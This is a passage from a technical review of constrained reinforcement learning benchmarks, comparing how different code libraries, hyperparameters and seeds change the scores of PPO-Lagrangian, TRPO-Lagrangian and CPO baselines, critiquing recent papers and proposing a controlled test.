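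The weight of the entropy bonus mattered as well as the clipping range. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return on Push to 70.1. The effects depended on the task. On Reach, lowering the clipping range to 0.1 raised the return from 38.0 to 108.7, just below FOCOPS's 112.9, but on Goal it raised the return only from 33.9 to 37.2.

The clipping range is a listed hyperparameter, so readers can at least see its value. But the cost in the table barely changes, probably because the multiplier keeps adjusting the penalty until the cost is near the limit, even if the policy earns much less reward than it could. A researcher who checks only whether the baseline satisfies the constraint therefore wouldn't notice that it is badly tuned.

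### SafePO and OmniSafe scores

Ji and colleagues and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* both report results with a cost limit of 25. SafePO's documentation gives 10 million training steps for every robot except Doggo, and OmniSafe used the same number. The results are most comparable on the velocity tasks, because both libraries' documentation refers to version 1 of those tasks. OmniSafe's navigation results are for version 0, but Ji and colleagues' results table doesn't give version numbers.

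The table shows return and cost, in that order, on five of the 14 tasks that appear in both benchmarks.

| Task | Library | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper velocity | SafePO | 1348 / 22.3 | 1378 / 17.7 | 1713 / 12.1 |
| | OmniSafe | 962 / 14.0 | 1392 / 11.2 | 1714 / 13.4 |
| Walker2d velocity | SafePO | 2757 / 4.9 | 3210 / 19.2 | 2441 / 20.2 |
| | OmniSafe | 2982 / 13.5 | 3207 / 15.0 | 2075 / 21.9 |
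| Humanoid velocity | SafePO | 6587 / 19.0 | 6552 / 59.9 | 6486 / 0.2 |
| | OmniSafe | 6624 / 5.9 | 6551 / 59.6 | 6465 / 0.2 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | SafePO | 12.5 / 37.6 | 19.0 / 22.9 | 20.5 / 27.4 |
| | OmniSafe | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 | 20.5 / 28.8 |
| Point Button, level 1 | SafePO | 5.8 / 33.0 | 7.1 / 32.3 | 3.2 / 40.2 |
| | OmniSafe | 4.6 / 20.8 | 6.9 / 31.2 | 4.0 / 40.0 |

The largest relative difference in return among the velocity tasks is for PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, where OmniSafe's return is 29% lower. But OmniSafe's standard deviation is 753, so the two results are compatible.

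The ranking is mostly the same in SafePO and OmniSafe. On all six velocity tasks, the same algorithm has the highest return among those within the cost limit. The outcome differs on three of the eight navigation tasks, each time because only one library has an algorithm within the limit. In one of these cases, TRPO-Lagrangian on Point Button at level 2 is within the limit in SafePO, with an average cost of 24.94, but not in OmniSafe, where the average is 25.10.

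This agreement is less convincing because the results may not be independent. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost on Humanoid is 59.85 in one table and 59.56 in the other. With a standard deviation of 117 in OmniSafe, separate experiments would rarely agree so closely. Unconstrained PPO has the same cost, 159.28, on Point Goal at level 2 in both tables. The libraries may share some runs or data as well as developers, so their agreement is weak evidence that another group could reproduce the scores.

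In both libraries, CPO stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks and exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks. Ray and colleagues suggested that CPO failed in Safety Gym because the tasks there were harder than those in the 2017 study. The results from the two libraries support the idea that the task matters, since each library ran the same algorithm on both kinds of task.

### Three implementations of CPO on the same tasks

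Ji and colleagues also compared SafePO with two older codebases, OpenAI's safety-starter-agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms. The comparison includes three implementations of CPO on the same tasks, so it comes closer to the experiment missing from the earlier dispute about CPO.

The table gives averages calculated from their results on four navigation tasks (Point and Car, each on Goal and Button at level 1) and six velocity tasks. The first number is the return relative to PPO, and the second is the cost as a multiple of the limit.

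| Algorithm | Program | Navigation | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.28 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| | safety-starter-agents | 0.34 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.80 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.44 / 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.98 |
| | safety-starter-agents | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 0.84 |
| | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.85 |
| CPO | SafePO | 0.44 / 1.52 | 0.54 / 0.49 |
| | safety-starter-agents | 0.70 / 2.79 | 0.31 / 1.02 |
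| | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18 / 2.46 | 0.30 / 0.84 |

All three implementations of CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, so the violations in Ray and colleagues' benchmark were not unique to safety-starter-agents. But the size of the violation varied greatly. On Point Button, the average cost was about 40 in SafePO, 75 in safety-starter-agents and 81 in RL-Safety-Algorithms. Despite their similar costs, safety-starter-agents achieved 70% of PPO's return and RL-Safety-Algorithms only 3%. The implementation and its settings therefore seem to affect both how far CPO exceeds the limit and how much return it achieves.

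Observation normalization may explain part of the difference on the velocity tasks. On Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's return in SafePO, which normalizes observations, but only 7% in safety-starter-agents, which does not. However, the programs also differ in other ways, such as network size, and Ji and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

The ranking is less stable between SafePO and safety-starter-agents than between SafePO and OmniSafe. In the first comparison, the best of the three algorithms within the cost limit is the same on four of the ten tasks and different on five. On the remaining task, two algorithms in safety-starter-agents have equal returns. Three of the five changes depend on a difference of 0.01 in relative return between algorithms in safety-starter-agents, so they could easily be due to chance.

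Ji and colleagues made this comparison to check SafePO against existing code. They don't report the settings or training lengths for the older programs, or how much they tuned those programs for the velocity tasks. An older program's low score could therefore come from an unsuitable default rather than from its code.

Libraries can also differ considerably without a cost limit. In OmniSafe's comparison of ordinary PPO after a million steps, its return on HalfCheetah was 3,507, compared with 6,299 for Tianshou and 5,075 for Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement learning libraries. On Hopper, OmniSafe scored highest, with 2,680 compared with 1,835 for Tianshou and 839 for Stable-Baselines3. Stable-Baselines3 used separate settings for each task, so the comparison reflects differences in tuning as well as code.

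## Baselines borrowed from different code bases

Researchers who propose a constrained algorithm can write their own baselines, run the original code or take the baselines from a library. If two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian behave differently, this choice can determine whether the new algorithm appears better. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much implementations of the same algorithm differ when they receive the same hyperparameters. Its experiments have no cost limit, so they provide only indirect evidence about constrained baselines.

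Hundal and colleagues also found 23 papers that treat different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. Sixteen appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. Some papers replaced an algorithm's original code with another version, and others switched between versions within one set of experiments. The conference search covered only papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries, so the count doesn't show how common the practice is.

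### Five PPO programs on 56 Atari games

Hundal and colleagues compared the PPO implementations in OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, Tianshou and RLlib. They gave all five nearly the same settings as the original PPO and trained five agents per implementation on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 agents in total. An agent's score is its mean reward over the last 100 training episodes, rescaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1.

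Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat the human tester in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15% of theirs. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. RLlib's scores remain unexplained, but could be due to a configuration mistake by Hundal and colleagues. The gap may therefore be poor evidence of differences in the PPO code itself. Still, a researcher who follows a misleading example when setting up a baseline will get a weak one.

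Across all games, none of the three stronger programs was clearly better than another. But their mean rewards differed significantly on nine individual games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, chance would produce about three such results. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, only four of the nine differences remain significant: Atlantis, ChopperCommand, DoubleDunk and Krull.

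The table shows mean rewards on six of the nine games. In the last column, Baselines has the same limit on episode length as the other two programs.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, same episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| ChopperCommand | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
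| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stop an episode after 108,000 frames, while Baselines uses an older environment library that allows longer episodes by default. Setting the same limit removed the significant differences on Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis. The longer episodes had more than doubled Baselines' reward on Atlantis but lowered it on the other two games.

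Hundal and colleagues also found that PyTorch and TensorFlow clip gradients differently, and that Baselines averages gradients over parallel processes. The gaps remained when they switched off gradient clipping in all three programs, and also when they switched off the averaging in Baselines. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a difference found by reading code matters. This also applies to the errors in OmniSafe's CPO code, because none of the studies discussed above measured their effect on scores.

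Results on six games still differed after the change to the episode limit, though only the difference on ChopperCommand would pass the Bonferroni threshold. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to differences in value clipping and time-limit handling. Both are plausible causes, but Hundal and colleagues report no test of either.

### Different conclusions with another DDPG program

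Hundal and colleagues then asked whether changing the implementation could change a paper's conclusions. They repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which recommended hyperparameters for DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. They kept the HalfCheetah task but used the DDPG implementation from Stable Baselines3, with five runs per setting.

| Choice | Original conclusion | Result with Stable Baselines3 |
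|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 400 and 300 units best | 400 and 300 no better than 100 and 100; both better than 100, 50 and 25 |
| Reward scale | No scaling best | No clear difference between the three scales |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

The replication study describes two of the three outcomes as flipped. In both cases, an advantage disappeared, but no setting that had lost in the original study became the winner. The study counts one setting as better than another only if the confidence interval for the probability that it beats the other excludes 50% and has an upper end above 75%. With only five runs per setting, a real advantage could fail this strict test. The replication shows that the original recommendations do not reliably carry over to another program, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

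### What carries over to constrained control

The 50% and 15% figures come from Atari, so they can't be used to estimate how far two versions of PPO-Lagrangian would differ. Atari agents choose from a short list of actions, so the initial spread of continuous actions and the clipping of motor commands don't affect their results. They also see images, whose pixel values have a known range, whereas a robot's observations can mix joint angles, speeds and sensor readings on different scales.

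Every Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the episode-length problem cannot arise there in the same form. It could arise in a custom task, where it would also change the constraint. A limit of 25 costly steps is twice as strict for an episode of 2,000 steps as for one of 1,000, so two programs with the same limit but different episode lengths would solve different problems.

The Atari study also measures only reward. In tasks with a cost limit, an implementation difference may affect the return but not the cost, as with the clipping range in CRAX.

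### Baselines in four recent studies

The table compares how four studies from 2025 and 2026 set up their comparisons. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new update rule for the Lagrange multiplier. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic penalty to PPO-Lagrangian. The other two, the CRAX benchmark and the study of Lagrange multipliers by Spoor and colleagues, do not promote a new algorithm.

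| Study | Baseline code | Compared methods share code | Tuning | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OmniSafe | Yes | Three parameters of the new method varied, one PID result shown for comparison | 5, but 3 against four further algorithms |
| Ding and colleagues | Own versions in the RSL-RL library | Yes | New method's penalty varied, no baseline tuning described | 5 for the new method, apparently 1 in the comparisons |
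| Tomilin and colleagues | Own versions in JAX | Yes | Defaults in the main comparison, separate sweeps for each method | 10 |
| Spoor and colleagues | OmniSafe | Yes | 25 values for a fixed multiplier, one PID setting | 10 |

None of the four studies compares a new method in one code base with a baseline from another. Four studies are too few to establish that the field has abandoned this practice, but they show which problems remain when the new method and the baseline share code.

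A claimed improvement is easier to judge when we know how much implementations of the same algorithm can differ. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian differed in cost by up to 0.31 times the cost limit on navigation tasks, or about 8 costly steps at a limit of 25. Their returns differed by a factor of 1.7. These differences are only a rough yardstick, since tasks and measures vary from paper to paper.

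### The ADRC multiplier

Zhang and colleagues borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from control engineering. Instead of comparing the cost with the limit d from the start, their rule compares it with a target r that begins at the current cost and gradually falls to d. An additional component estimates how noise and policy changes disturb the cost, with a gain ω that adapts during training. Once the target has reached d, the rule becomes

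$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)\,(J_C-d)+(k_d+\omega)\,\dot J_C+\omega k_p\int (J_C-d)\,dt ,$$

where $\dot J_C$ is the rate of change of the cost, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants. For a fixed ω, this is a PID rule with gains $K_P=k_p+\omega k_d$, $K_D=k_d+\omega$ and $K_I=\omega k_p$, as Zhang and colleagues prove. A comparison with PID is therefore partly a comparison of gains.

On four tasks with the Car and Racecar robots, the new rule lowered PPO's average cost during training by 12 to 35 compared with PID, more than the rough yardstick of 8. With TRPO on the same tasks, the reductions were only 6 to 9.

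An ablation on the Racecar Goal task shows how much the gains could matter. Without the moving target, the method differs from PID mainly in its gains and how they adapt, yet its average cost was 36.4, compared with 46.4 for PID. The complete method's average cost was 21.2. Zhang and colleagues also varied $k_p$ and got average costs of 39.9 at 1, 21.2 at 0.1 and 15.4 at 0.01. Changing this constant moved the cost by about as much as replacing PID with the complete method. Every tested value gave a lower average cost than PID, which supports the new rule, but a similar search over PID's gains might have narrowed the gap.

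The baseline results are also inconsistent within the paper. TRPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 43.7 on Racecar Goal in one table and 61.5 in another. This difference of 17.8 is nearly as large as the new method's improvement in the first table, from 43.7 to 22.0. If the tables include different runs, the difference may be due to variation across seeds, which has a standard deviation of 21.6.

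Other inconsistencies look like clerical errors. The main results for DDPG and TD3 on Car Push reappear in the appendix under Car Goal, with the labels of the ordinary Lagrangian and PID baselines swapped. In one table, PID lowers DDPG's average cost from 35.0 to 28.4, and in the other it raises the cost from 28.4 to 35.0. A reader who reused these baseline scores would copy an error unrelated to the training code.

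A lower cost also doesn't always mean a better policy. On the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, the ADRC rule cut the share of episodes above the limit from 39% to 1%, but the average return fell from 1,448 to 1,081. PID's average cost was 24.4, just within the limit of 25 that the paper's figures imply. If the constraint applies to expected cost, as it does for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the ADRC rule gave up a quarter of the return to make the policy safer than the constraint required.

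### PPO-EAL

Ding and colleagues tested their method on two pole-balancing tasks, a robot arm, and a four-legged robot. All methods used the same network architecture within each task. Each constraint limits how often a quantity such as joint speed may exceed a threshold.

On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 27.07, PPO-EAL 27.54, and a variant that also reacts to changes in cost 27.59. All three satisfied the limits on joint position, speed and torque. The new methods lead by less than 2%, far less than the differences between libraries. Some of those differences don't apply here because the methods share code, and the number of runs is a greater concern.

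The printed uncertainties measure variation over the last 100 training steps, not between seeds. The PPO-EAL result comes from seed 42, which had the highest return of the five seeds Ding and colleagues tried. The five seeds averaged 27.36, which reduces the lead over PPO-Lagrangian from 0.47 to 0.29. Three of the other four seeds also exceeded at least one limit by more than Ding and colleagues dismiss as minor. The variant did better, with an average return of 27.52 and average violation rates within all three limits. Without results from several PPO-Lagrangian seeds, readers can't tell whether it was more or less reliable.

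The gap was much larger on the robot arm, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was 18.7 and PPO-EAL's was 35.4. But unconstrained PPO reached only 18.5, while every other constrained method reached at least 33. Removing a constraint cannot lower the best achievable return, so unconstrained PPO must have failed to find a much better policy. PPO-Lagrangian may have got stuck for the same reason, perhaps because of the seed or a setting that suited the other methods better. Further runs are needed before attributing this gap to the handling of the constraint.

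The published equations also leave a question about the method itself. In theory, its quadratic penalty depends on how far the cost exceeds the limit:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[J_C(\pi)-d\big]_+^2 ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the printed policy update, however, PPO's clipped cost surrogate takes the place of $J_C-d$. At the start of an update, all probability ratios are 1, so this surrogate equals the mean of the normalized cost advantages. If normalization includes centring, the mean over the batch is zero, and so is the penalty, even for a robot far above the limit. The penalty then discourages only further increases in predicted cost. If the program follows the printed update, it does not implement the penalty that the theory describes.

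Ding and colleagues also tested gear assembly on a real robot, where PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of 20 trials and ordinary PPO in 30%. This is a substantial practical improvement, but the experiment had no constrained baseline, so it is stronger evidence for training with a force limit than for PPO-EAL's way of enforcing one.

### Why a shared library is not enough

Running every method in the same library removes differences in simulators, networks and data collection, and is usually better than borrowing a baseline from an unrelated program. But shared settings can still suit one method better than another.

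The clipping range in CRAX is the clearest case. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 on Push helped PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O. All three then overtook FOCOPS, which doesn't use PPO's clipping, so the default had put them at a disadvantage. Across the sweeps, the return depended strongly on the shared reinforcement learning settings and much less on the settings specific to safety.

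Papers that share code also share its mistakes. If ten papers use a CPO implementation with the wrong sign in one formula, they may all report the same weakness in CPO, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. A second implementation can reveal such an error, although it makes individual comparisons less controlled.

A library can't make different safety requirements comparable either. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method based on shielding, which replaces an action that is too risky with one from a backup policy. The method limits the probability that the agent ever breaks a safety rule. PPO-Lagrangian limits the expected cost, so a policy with 20 hazard contacts in every episode satisfies a limit of 25 but always breaks a rule against any contact. Counting episodes with a violation would therefore favour shielding even if both methods were implemented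 perfectly.

Using more seeds reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct unsuitable defaults. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest version of each CRAX task and calculated the 95% confidence interval they would have obtained with fewer. Its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the results of the first runs were similar by chance. A small error bar from three seeds can therefore be misleading. But at a clipping range of 0.3, PPO-Lagrangian would still have looked weak on Push with 100 seeds, although the estimate would have been more precise.

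### A controlled test for PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO

Tomilin and colleagues' sweep is close to a controlled test of shared settings under a cost limit, but it omits TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. A test of the usual baselines would run PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO in one code base, each with and without the code-level details.

Observation normalization, initialization and value clipping can work the same way in all six. Annealing needs more care, because TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO would have to lower the KL limit δ instead of a learning rate. The multiplier's learning rate should fall in proportion.

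Reward scaling and advantage normalization belong in a separate experiment, because turning them on with the other details would make it hard to tell whether results changed because of better learning or a different response to cost. The CPO program's units and signs also need checking beforehand, because bugs would otherwise be mistaken for properties of the algorithm.

Each version should get the same tuning budget, and the final runs should use new seeds. The evaluation should include both navigation and velocity tasks, since CPO met the limit on one kind and missed it on the other in SafePO and OmniSafe.

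The researchers could then calculate AAI, the larger of the two effects of changing the algorithm, and ACLI, the larger of the two effects of adding the details, separately for return and constraint violation. They should compute the violation, max(0, J_C − d), for each trained policy before averaging, so that policies with costs below the limit d don't offset those above it.

With three algorithms, AAI and ACLI are best calculated for two at a time. A single AAI for all three would be the largest of six differences, while ACLI would be the largest of only three. The choice of algorithm would then tend to look more important simply because it had more chances to produce a large difference.

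The following numbers are hypothetical.

| Algorithm | Details | Return | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | off | 12 | 3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | on | 18 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | off | 14 | 2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | on | 17 | 2 |
| CPO | off | 20 | 30 |
| CPO | on | 19 | 12 |

Switching between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian changes the return by |18 − 17| = 1 with the implementation details and |12 − 14| = 2 without them, so AAI, the larger of the two, is 2. The details add 6 to PPO-Lagrangian's return and 3 to TRPO-Lagrangian's, so ACLI is 6. The values for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

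| Pair (hypothetical) | Return: AAI | Return: ACLI | Violation: AAI | Violation: ACLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian and CPO | 8 | 6 | 27 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO | 6 | 3 | 28 | 18 |

In this example, the details affect return more than the choice between the two Lagrangian methods does, and they reverse which method has the higher return. A paper that compared PPO-Lagrangian with the details to a borrowed TRPO-Lagrangian without them would report that PPO-Lagrangian leads by 4. With the same details in both, PPO-Lagrangian leads by 1 or trails by 2.

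The choice of algorithm matters more in the comparisons with CPO, but the implementation details still reduce CPO's violation from 30 to 12. Looking only at return would hide this, because CPO's return barely changes. CPO's return is also not directly comparable with the others, since some of it may come from exceeding the limit. Lowering CPO's target in further runs until its actual cost is about 25 would allow a more direct comparison.

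The full test would be large but feasible. With four tasks and ten seeds, the six versions need 240 final runs. Tuning each version on each task with 20 settings and three seeds adds 1,440. At 10 million steps per run, the total is 16.8 billion steps. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak simulation speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second for Safety-Gymnasium and 340,000 to about a million for CRAX. At those rates, simulation alone would take 10 to 65 days on Safety-Gymnasium but less than 14 hours on CRAX. However, someone would first have to add TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO to CRAX.
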